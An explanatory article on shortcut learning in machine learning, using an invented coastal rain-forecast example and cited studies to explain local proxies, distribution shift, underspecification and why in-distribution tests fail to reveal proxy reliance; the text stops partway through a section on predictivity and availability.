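# Shortcut learning through local proxies: how a model can pass a test in one environment while relying on a variable that fails elsewhere

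## What a local proxy is and how it becomes a shortcut

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a model gives right answers for a reason that holds only where its training data came from. The model does well on tests with similar data and badly elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases from image recognition, language processing, game-playing programs and hiring software under this name. It also describes a similar, older case from animal research, in which rats in a maze used the smell of the paint on the walls to distinguish fine shades of colour. Their apparent ability to see these differences surprised the experimenters, because rats see colour poorly, and it disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

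### A rain forecast that works on the coast

In an invented example, a company trains a model to forecast rain from the records of one coastal station. Rain there arrives with fronts from the sea, which also bring humid air. The rain is produced by lifting, in which air rises, expands and cools to saturation, and its vapour condenses into drops. The station has no instrument that measures lifting directly, only an index calculated from pressure, wind and temperature that is often wrong. A single sensor measures humidity accurately. The model learns to predict rain when the air is humid, and it passes its test on days from the same station.

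The company then installs the model in an inland valley. On calm, clear nights there, the ground chills the air just above it until fog forms. The morning humidity is close to its maximum, so the model forecasts rain, but none falls because nothing lifts the air.

During **training**, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. This produces a **decision rule**, a fixed relation between inputs and answers, such as "humid means rain". An **environment** is a setting that produces data in its own way, such as a region, a hospital, a camera site, a time period or a simulator. The coast and the valley are different environments.

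A **core variable** is an input whose relation to the right answer stays the same in every environment where the model has to work. In the example, the core variable is rising air that cools to saturation, and the model gets information about it only through the noisy index. A **local proxy** is an input, such as humidity in the example, that correlates with the right answer in the training environment for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. A **shortcut** is a learned decision rule that relies on a local proxy, scores well in the training environment, and fails where the proxy's relation to the answer changes.

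An **in-distribution test** checks the model on new cases drawn in the same way as the training data, usually a random part of the records that developers set aside before training. An **out-of-distribution test** uses cases drawn in a systematically different way, such as from another region.

### Four nested sets of rules

To illustrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When location no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the objects' location and ignore their shape.

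The training pictures don't establish shape as the right basis for the answer, because at least three rules fit them: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish between these rules. A test with random object sizes would eliminate pixel counting, and one with random locations would eliminate the location rule.

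The paper uses this to classify decision rules into four nested sets. Each set in the table contains the one below it, and each example belongs to its own set but not to the one below.

| Set of rules | Stars and moons | Rain at the coast |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears | Forecast rain every day |
| Rules that solve the training data | Memorise every training picture | Look up the date in the station's records |
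| Rules that also pass the in-distribution test | Go by location | Humid means rain |
| The intended rule | Go by shape | Rain when rising air cools to saturation |

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but differs from the intended rule. Most real tasks are less tidy than this scheme. A rule can sort stars and moons without error, but no rule forecasts rain perfectly, so for the rain model, "solve" has to mean something like "do about as well as the available readings allow".

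### How environments differ

Only some differences between places make the humidity rule less accurate. Suppose the company moves the model to another harbour on the same coast, where humid days are more common but each is just as likely to bring rain. This is a **covariate shift**: the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts it with concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Moving the model to the valley causes a **correlation shift**, a change in the strength or direction of the correlation between a proxy and the answer.

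Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned correlation shift into a number. Take a feature z that does not determine the answer y, and let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test environments. For a feature with a few separate values, their formula becomes

D = ½ · Σ_z √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

where z runs over the values that occur in both environments. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either one, and D always lies between 0 and 1. Coloured handwritten digits give a feel for the scale. In the version that Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, used, the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in another. If both colours and both labels are equally common, D comes to 0.8.

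The same event can count as both kinds of shift, which causes some confusion in the literature. Moving the stars to new corners changes which pictures occur but not which of them contain a star. This is a covariate shift over whole pictures, but a correlation shift over the single feature "location", because top right no longer means star. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) can therefore warn that models under covariate shift often turn out to rely on spurious features, even though the relation between the full input and the answer has not changed. In contrast, the rain model's readings never completely determine the answer, and in the valley the same index value with the same humidity goes with a lower chance of rain, so p(y|x) itself has changed.

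### Presence, use and failure

Discussions of shortcuts often fail to distinguish three facts: humidity is correlated with rain in the coastal records, the model's forecasts depend on humidity, and the forecasts fail in the valley. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

A proxy can be present in the data without the model using it. Geirhos and colleagues call its presence a "shortcut opportunity" and point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used location as a shortcut on the same stars and moons. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation as a property of the data and say that a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on one. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts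 in Deep Networks* (2025), it is still unclear which of the available correlations a network picks up in training. That study compared image networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data and found that no single layer was responsible for the shortcuts. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

A model can also use a proxy for years without failing, as the rain model would if it never left the coast. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) make this point about software that detects fake speech. They say a model has a shortcut dependency when the training data ties an incidental feature to the label and the model's internal representation encodes that feature. They call the later drop in performance "the observable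 symptom, not the definition". Because a network may encode information that its output ignores, they also alter the suspect feature in the recordings and check whether detection gets worse.

The third fact, failure, has several causes besides shortcuts. For example, an overfitted model has learned quirks of its particular training cases, like the rule that looks up dates. It fails even the in-distribution test, which a model relying on a shortcut passes.

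Data leakage is a fault in the test. Information about the test answers slips into training, which makes the score too high even as an estimate for the training environment. If the company puts one hour of a storm in the training data and the next hour in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the storm. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) reports a similar fault in research on choosing optimisation algorithms. The usual benchmark there contains many variants of each mathematical function, and a common procedure splits those variants between training and test. Critics objected that this procedure measures how well a model recognises the function. A better split fixes leakage but does not stop the model from learning "humid means rain", because every coastal day supports that rule, however carefully the company separates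 the days.

Unfamiliar input is a different problem. Rubio and colleagues give the example of speech sent through a telephone codec that was absent from training, which makes almost any detector worse, including one that learned the right features. Ye and colleagues call the corresponding change "diversity shift", in which one environment contains feature values that the other lacks. A rain model trained on coastal records may fail in the mountains simply because the air there is colder than any in those records.

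### Three ways a proxy arises

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish three ways an irrelevant attribute can become correlated with the answer. The attribute and the answer may share a cause, the answer may cause the attribute, or selection during data production may create the correlation.

Humidity and rain on the coast share a cause, the front. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a similar example. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from night-time light, even though changing the tide would not change the light. The predictions would be worse under thick cloud or near a city, because clouds and artificial light also affect brightness.

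An effect of the answer can also serve as a proxy. Müller and colleagues use the example of estimating how much petrol a car consumes. Within one country and a short period, the owner's spending on petrol is a simple and accurate predictor. But spending is an effect of consumption that also depends on prices and taxes, which differ between countries and over time. The car model, speed limits, terrain and the owner's driving habits are causes of consumption, and their influence is much less likely to change between countries. Müller and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, since including spending improves the estimate as long as prices hold steady.

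Data collection also creates proxies. A well-documented one in fake-speech detection is the silence around the words. In the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public benchmarks for this task, features of the non-speech intervals strongly separated real from fake recordings in both the training and the evaluation data. In the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, where those intervals are trimmed, the separation nearly vanishes. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings, and the detection cost of one detector, very low on untouched recordings, rose by 43 to 66 times its original value. The synthesis software produces the silences, so they are partly a result of the speech being fake. They are such a reliable sign because the corpus contains only a limited range of this software.

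More data does not necessarily help. When the same researchers added ASVspoof 5 training data, which still has its silences, to the 2019 set, the association in the training data grew stronger. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations caused by sampling from those that exist in the world. Better sampling can remove the first kind, but waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative photo collection would contain that correlation.

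Some writers add chance to the list. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, names sampling noise as one source. A coincidence in a small sample tends to disappear in the next sample from the same environment, so an in-distribution test can catch it. This makes it closer to overfitting than to shortcut learning.

The right remedy depends on how the proxy came to be linked to the answer. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single fixed statistical constraint on a model works for all the mechanisms. If the proxy and the answer share a cause, what the model extracts from its input should carry no information about the proxy. If the answer causes the proxy, or selection links them, that requirement should apply only among cases with the same answer. In general, the mechanism can't be identified from the data alone, so someone who knows how the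 data came about has to specify it.

### A definition by conditional independence

Tanaka and colleagues give one of the most compact formal definitions. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part and require two things:

In training: P(answer | core, spurious) ≠ P(answer | core)

In deployment: P(answer | core, spurious) = P(answer | core)

During training, the spurious part therefore carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious part. In the rain example, the core part is the noisy index. On the coast, humidity helps a forecaster who already knows the index, because it can help reveal a front that the index missed. In the valley, humidity doesn't help if rain is no more common on humid mornings than on dry ones with the same index.

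Their own experiment shows this pattern. A model used numerical features of a problem to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on it. They then stretched the problems' values in a way that affects neither algorithm. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 both times. The extra features had improved predictions on the original problems but made them worse on the stretched ones.

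Read strictly, though, the definition excludes the star-and-moon experiment. Shape is enough to determine whether a picture shows a star, so location adds no information even in training, but the network still learned location. The definition also fits poorly when a proxy's correlation reverses. If humid mornings in the valley are mostly rainless, humidity is still informative there, in the opposite direction, unless the index already determines whether it will rain.

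The definition in the survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues has a different problem. It requires a spurious attribute to occur with more than one class in the training data, as humidity does when some humid days stay dry. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The stars and moons are an example, since the two shapes never shared a corner in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) noted that the field still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argued that any such definition has to compare features with one another.

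Müller and colleagues first define what makes a relation stable. A set of variables has an invariant relation to the answer if the probability of each answer, given those variables, is the same in every environment. This fits the idea of a core variable well, and it does not require a core variable to cause the answer. A measuring device's reading is an effect of the answer, but it is still a good predictor as long as the device works the same way in every environment. For example, a flow meter in the fuel line would qualify, but money spent on petrol would not.

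### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal because it stems from coincidence or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, read 65 in depth, and found four meanings. Depending on the meaning, a correlation is spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, if it fails to generalise to unseen data, if a human would not use it, or if using it does harm.

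In practice, a variable can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Night-time light is a spurious predictor of tides in the statistical sense, but it may still generalise well enough. Abusive posts online mention minority groups disproportionately often, and the pattern is stable, but a filter that relies on it will remove innocent posts that mention the same groups. Likeness to humans is an odd standard for a medical system whose makers want it to outperform doctors. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer intends. Geirhos and colleagues had also conceded that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

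In the bird photographs, the water in the background is spurious if the task is to name the type of bird. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Automatic methods still require judgement. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to recover a suspect factor from the change in a model's weights during further training, but in practice someone who knows the domain must decide whether that factor is worth removing.

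The generalisation sense of "spurious" is the closest to "local proxy". *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines spurious correlations as relationships that are prone to change between training and test distributions. This definition depends on which distributions are considered. Bell and Wang note that if a correlation must hold under every possible distribution, then all correlations are spurious, because some possible distribution breaks each of them.

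The objection is right about the choice of task and environments. Someone has to make that choice, and a company that will only ever forecast for the coast has good reason to keep humidity in its model. But once the company adds the valley, whether humidity is correlated with rain there is something to measure, whatever the developer intended. The harder practical problem is that few developers can list every environment their model will face. Even the coast can become a different environment if the fronts change course, and the rule would then fail at the station where the model learned it.

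## Why a test in the training environment does not reveal the proxy

Before the company sent its rain model inland, it tested the model on coastal days that it had kept out of training, and the model did well. The score was accurate, but it gave no warning about the valley. The argument for why has four steps:

1. A score on held-out coastal days estimates how often the model is right on the coast.
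2. Two rules that give the same forecast on nearly every coastal day get nearly the same score.
3. The rule "humid means rain" and a rule based on rising air can give the same forecast on nearly every coastal day.
4. A good score therefore fits both rules, and nobody can tell from it which one the model learned.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a standard test as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future cases drawn in the same way as the training data. Holding out a whole stretch of coast instead of random days would make a harder test.

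Two rules that give different answers on a share d of the cases can differ in accuracy by at most d, because on all the other cases they are both right or both wrong. Rules that disagree on 1% of days therefore differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 days with a score around 90%, chance alone moves the score by about one point, so a gap of that size is hard to detect.

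How often the rules agree depends on the environment. In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and location agreed every time, so d was zero. D'Amour and colleagues give a clearer example from epidemic forecasting. In the standard model of an epidemic, a disease spreads at a transmission rate β, and each patient stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so the two versions fit the early counts equally well. If the epidemic runs its course, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and under 5% in the second.

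D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks. The forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D, yet all of these fits would have passed a test on more early case counts. This is **underspecification**, in which several decision rules do equally well in training and in-distribution testing. The rule that training produces then depends on something other than accuracy, such as a starting value chosen for convenience.

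### A larger test set

A large enough test set can show which model is most accurate on data from the same source. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a 2025 study, describes sets of 50 models for classifying medical images. Accuracy within a set differed by up to 16% on the available test images, yet statistical tests gave no evidence that the models' true error rates differed. Models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. The researchers would have needed more images from the same source to find out which model was most accurate on it.

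A larger test set from the training environment would not reveal which variable a model relies on. As the test set grows, each rule's score approaches its true accuracy in that environment. If two rules agree on every case there, they get the same score on a test of any size. If they disagree on a few cases, a large enough test shows which is more accurate there, but that rule may be the one that fails elsewhere. More training data has the same limitation. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

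### The days on which the rules disagree

A better objection is that the rules must sometimes disagree. On a humid coastal day without rising air, the humidity rule wrongly forecasts rain. A careful developer could collect such errors and notice the pattern.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a method that looks for shortcuts among the images a model has trouble with. On most of the benchmarks, the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in an unusually large share of these images. But the method needs errors to inspect, and on one benchmark, Spawrious M2M-hard, there were almost none. Each class appeared in two locations during training, the validation images came only from those locations, and the model made between zero and five errors per class.

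The objection also assumes that the core variable is right whenever the two rules disagree. In the rain example it is often wrong, because the station has only a noisy index of lifting. Li (2026) works out this case in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*.

In Li's model, the answer is yes or no, here rain or no rain, and both are equally common. The model has two yes-or-no signals, a core signal that is right equally often in every environment and a proxy whose reliability varies between environments. The signals make their errors independently. Li measures a signal's strength by its correlation with the answer, r. The signal is right (1 + r)/2 of the time, so it is always right when r is 1, right half the time when r is 0, and wrong more often than right when r is negative.

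In the setting that Li simulated, the core signal has a correlation γ = 0.55 everywhere, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.80 in training. For the rain model, this means that the index is right on 77.5% of days, and humidity on 90% of coastal days. The two can disagree in two ways:

- The index is right and humidity is wrong: 0.775 × 0.10 = 7.75% of days.
- Humidity is right and the index is wrong: 0.225 × 0.90 = 20.25% of days.

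In total, the two rules disagree on 28% of coastal days, and humidity is right on 72% of those. A forecaster who studied those days one by one would conclude that humidity is the better guide, and on the coast that is correct. The humidity rule scores 12.5 points higher on the test, but it will fail in the valley.

If the company knew that the index cannot do better than 77.5%, it could infer from the 90% score that the model relies on something else. But few developers know in advance how well the core variables alone could do.

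### When the proxy wins and when it does harm

The result at a new site depends on the correlation between humidity and rain there. Li compared correlations of 0.70 and −0.30. The table uses 0.70 for another harbour and −0.30 for the valley, and adds an intermediate case from the same formula.

| Site | Correlation of humidity with rain | Accuracy of the humidity rule | Accuracy of the index rule |
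|---|---|---|---|
| Training coast | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Another harbour | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Inland plain | 0.20 | 60% | 77.5% |
| Valley | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The proxy's correlation is ρ_train in training and ρ_new at the new site. The index rule has an error rate of (1 − γ)/2 everywhere, while the humidity rule has an error rate of (1 − ρ_train)/2 in training and (1 − ρ_new)/2 at the new site.

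- **Training prefers the proxy when ρ_train > γ.** The humidity rule then makes fewer errors on the training data. On the coast, 0.80 exceeds 0.55.
- **The proxy does harm when ρ_new < γ.** The humidity rule's extra error at the new site is (γ − ρ_new)/2. At the other harbour this is −7.5 points, so humidity is still the better choice. On the plain it is 17.5 points, and in the valley 42.5.
- **Accuracy falls below chance when ρ_new < 0.** Humidity is then wrong more often than right, and a coin toss would do better.

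The company can estimate ρ_train from its coastal records, but those records contain no information about ρ_new. Even a developer who discovers that the model relies on humidity cannot tell from coastal data whether this will cause harm inland. Li makes the same point about diagnostic tools in general, noting that evidence from training may reveal a shortcut but not which side of the harm threshold the next environment is on.

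Training doesn't literally choose between two ready-made rules, so Li also analysed a model that learns a weight for each signal. The model adds up the weighted signals and forecasts rain if the total is positive. Training uses logistic loss, which is small when the total lies far on the correct side of zero, plus a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights. Now take any version of this model that gives the index more weight than humidity, and swap the two weights. The penalty stays the same, but the loss falls by

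(ρ_train − γ)/2 × (weight of index − weight of humidity).

As long as ρ_train exceeds γ, every such swap helps, so the best model gives humidity more weight than the index. With only two yes-or-no signals, the one with more weight decides every forecast, and the index affects only the model's confidence. The trained model is therefore right and wrong on the same days as the rule "humid means rain".

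If the training data come from several environments, ρ_train is the average of their correlations, weighted by each environment's share of the data. If a quarter of the training days came from the valley, the average would be 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × (−0.30) = 0.525. This is just below 0.55, so the trained model would rely on the index.

Li's sample-size bound also shows how little a larger coastal dataset helps. With n independent training cases and a difference Δ = ρ_train − γ, the proxy rule makes fewer errors than the core rule with a probability of at least

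1 − exp(−nΔ²/8).

With Δ = 0.25, the bound becomes 1 − exp(−n/128), so humidity wins with probability at least 95% after 384 days and at least 99% after 590. The bound is loose, since a normal approximation already gives about 99% at 100 days. The same calculation applies when the two rules are compared on held-out days, so a larger coastal test only makes the humidity rule more certain to come out ahead.

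Li's model simplifies real weather data. Humidity is continuous, so a real model could treat 85% and 99% differently. Consecutive days also tend to have similar weather, so 384 days carry less information than 384 independent cases. And the errors of the two signals are unlikely to be independent, because a weak front might fail both to raise the humidity and to move the index. The independence assumption matters less than it seems, though. If the index is right on 77.5% of days and humidity on 90%, humidity must be right more often when they disagree, whatever the pattern of errors. In the extreme case, where humidity fails only on days when the index also fails, the two disagree on 12.5% of days and humidity is right on all of them. Li's simulations check the theory but are not evidence of how often real data cross the thresholds.

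### When the core signal makes no errors

If the company buys an instrument that detects rising air perfectly (γ = 1), the objection about disagreements becomes sound. Humidity is then wrong whenever the two signals disagree, and a developer who looks at those days will see the error.

Li proves that a model trained in this setting makes no errors in any environment, as long as humidity is positively but imperfectly correlated with rain in training. The model still gives humidity some weight. Logistic loss is lower when correct forecasts are more confident, and humidity points to the correct forecast on nine coastal days out of ten, so giving it some weight makes the model more confident on most days. The ridge penalty adds to this effect because it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one.

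With a penalty strength of 0.1, for example, Li's equations give a weight of about 1.36 for the core signal and 0.69 for humidity. If both signals point to rain, the model forecasts rain with a probability of about 89%. If the air is rising but dry, the probability falls to about 66%. The model still forecasts rain, correctly, because the core signal has the larger weight. In the valley, where the signals would disagree on most days, the model would be less confident more often but would still make no mistakes. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so it does not reveal the proxy in either place.

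This protection fails if the proxy is also perfect in training, as location was for the stars and moons. Li's equations then give both signals the same weight, so the signals cancel out when they conflict, and the model has no basis for an answer. The protection also doesn't extend to every simple model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can fail because of a spurious correlation, even on tasks that should be easy. It traces these failures to two kinds of skew that such correlations create in the data, one geometric and one statistical. Neural networks may even rely on a proxy that predicts less well than the core variable, for reasons that the next section explains.

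### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the problem with the noisy index from the problem with the perfect instrument. With the noisy index, the most accurate possible coastal forecaster relies on humidity. They call this a structural failure, because the training data conflict with what the developer wants. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have been based partly on information missing from the photograph, so the best predictor on that dataset had to use the ink.

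With underspecification, a good rule scores as well as any other, but nothing in training favors it. One can distinguish this from a structural conflict by comparing models that were trained in the same way and differ only by chance. They should fail in the same way under a structural conflict and in different ways under underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues ran this check by retraining models with a different random seed, the number that determines chance choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training cases. After confirming that the models tied on the standard in-distribution test, they gave them **stress tests**, which are built to separate decision rules that tie on that test.

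The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, all fine-tuned (trained further) from the same starting point. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the test photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

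| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test, and the copies that did slightly better on the standard test were not reliably better on the corrupted images. However, all 50 copies lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images, an average of 56 points, while the seed accounts for only a few points of difference between them. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not why they all do badly.

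The language experiments come closer to measuring reliance on a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models did about equally well, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman, and measured how closely each model's associations followed the share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the test score, so a model could be accurate without a strong gender association.

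Researchers found a similar pattern in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test can serve as a proxy, because staff order routine tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring. Fifteen versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three network designs, scored nearly the same on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their seed, these changes to the records altered decisions mostly for different cases. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information matched the original on the standard test, so the original could have reached its score without the proxy.

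A genetic example is closest to the rain model. Certain genetic variants usually occur together, so a variant that does not affect a trait can predict it almost as well as a neighbour that does. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure from data on a mostly British population, varying which variant represented each linked group. The models performed similarly on British test data, but their results varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British test was of little use for choosing a model that would also perform well on the non-British group.

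D'Amour and colleagues point out that these experiments probably understate the problem, because most of them varied only the random seed. Developers also make many other choices, such as learning rates and batch sizes, that could affect which of several solutions with equal test scores a model learns.

### Ties in later experiments

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) later ran a more controlled experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A model could accept strings with as many opening as closing parentheses, or accept strings whose parentheses nest properly. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, because each of the million training strings satisfied both or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings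 of the same kind.

The researchers then used strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as one that begins with a closing parenthesis. Most of the models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting, while deeper ones learned either rule, depending on their settings and random seed. A small group of models judged the new strings by the first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have failed half of the negative cases in training and they scored 99%. So even a developer who correctly worked out how such a model behaves on ordinary data could be wrong about how it behaves elsewhere.

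Speech recognition shows the same pattern as the toy parentheses problem, on a larger scale. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model with two billion parameters on audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice. For a model four times the size, trained with three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

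The study also tested whether such differences are only measurement noise. It enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups. The uncertainty interval for a single version became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.22. More varied training data did help. With 460 hours of audiobooks, the seed affected 23 of 30 fairness measures more than a large change in the model's audio compression did. With 960 hours, this was true of only 6. The experiments show that the versions learned different things, but not what those things were, so they do not identify a proxy.

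Another approach is to compare which inputs the tied models use. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, where the Rashomon effect means the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. They trained groups of 100 networks on sound, digit and image data and found that networks with similar accuracy could give the same answer to the same input while relying on different features. Their evidence comes from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to an answer, and they caution that these methods don't establish what causes the answer inside the network.

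*PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of language models of several sizes and found that accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. This consistency may not extend to stress tests, since D'Amour and colleagues also found close agreement on standard tests but divergence on stress tests.

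*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models that were nearly the best before a small covariate shift, such as a move to a slightly more humid harbour, remain nearly the best after it. The theorem does not apply to the valley, where the relation between the readings and rain also changes.

Ordinary test scores are also useful because accuracy inside and outside the training environment often rises together across different models. The BiT models, for instance, beat ResNet-50 on the standard test and on every stress test in the table. The score therefore helps in choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but it helps much less among models that are already tied. The trend can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when the training data has wrong labels and the input has irrelevant features, models that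 score higher in the training environment can do worse outside it.

Ties also make it harder to show that one method beats another, because a small advantage may come from a lucky seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations of medical-imaging comparisons to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed for such a claim.

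*ProbeAudit* (2026) compared two ways of choosing experiments to tell models apart. The researchers planted two shortcuts in a set of handwritten digits and created six kinds of model, which differed in how strongly the digits and the shortcuts predicted the answer. An automated procedure had to identify which kind it had been given by altering the test data in any of seven ways, such as reversing or removing a shortcut. With one attempt, it identified the right kind 62% of the time when it picked the alteration with the highest expected accuracy, and 89% of the time when it picked the alteration on which the candidates' results should differ most. With two attempts, the second method was always right.

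## Why networks may choose a proxy that predicts less well

In Li's model of the coastal forecaster, training favours humidity whenever humidity predicts rain better than the index does. Neural networks do not always follow this rule. In several experiments they relied on the less predictive of two features although they could have learned the other, and some lost accuracy even in the training environment. Which variable a network uses therefore depends on how easily the network can extract each one from its inputs, as well as on the correlations in the data.

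### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a variable. **Predictivity** is how often the variable, used alone, gives the right answer on the training data. **Availability** is how easily a model can extract the variable from its inputs, apart from how well it predicts. Ordinary data mix the two, so the researchers generated artificial data in which they could change one and hold the other fixed:

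1. Pick the answer y, which is −1 or +1 equally often.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1 around y·μ, where a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. In the main experiments the two numbers had a covariance of 0.6 among cases with the same answer.
3. Multiply each hidden number by an **amplification** factor and spread the result over 100 input values, along a random direction of its own.
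4. If desired, pass the result through several layers of a random nonlinear network. The number of layers is the feature's **nesting**.
5. Add the two results together and give the sum to the model.

The sign of a hidden number gives the right answer 90% of the time if μ is about 1.28, and 85% of the time if μ is about 1.04. Amplification does not change these accuracies, because multiplying a number by 64 does not alter its sign, but it does affect training. For a single weight on an input, a 64-fold amplification makes each correction to the weight 64 times as large, and each change in the weight then moves the output 64 times as far, so the output responds 64² = 4,096 times as fast. Nesting also preserves the information, but the network has to undo a nonlinear calculation to reach it.

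A model is not at fault for using the shortcut feature a little. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut feature and is right about 90.7% of the time, slightly more often than the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure **shortcut bias** as the excess over that classifier:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

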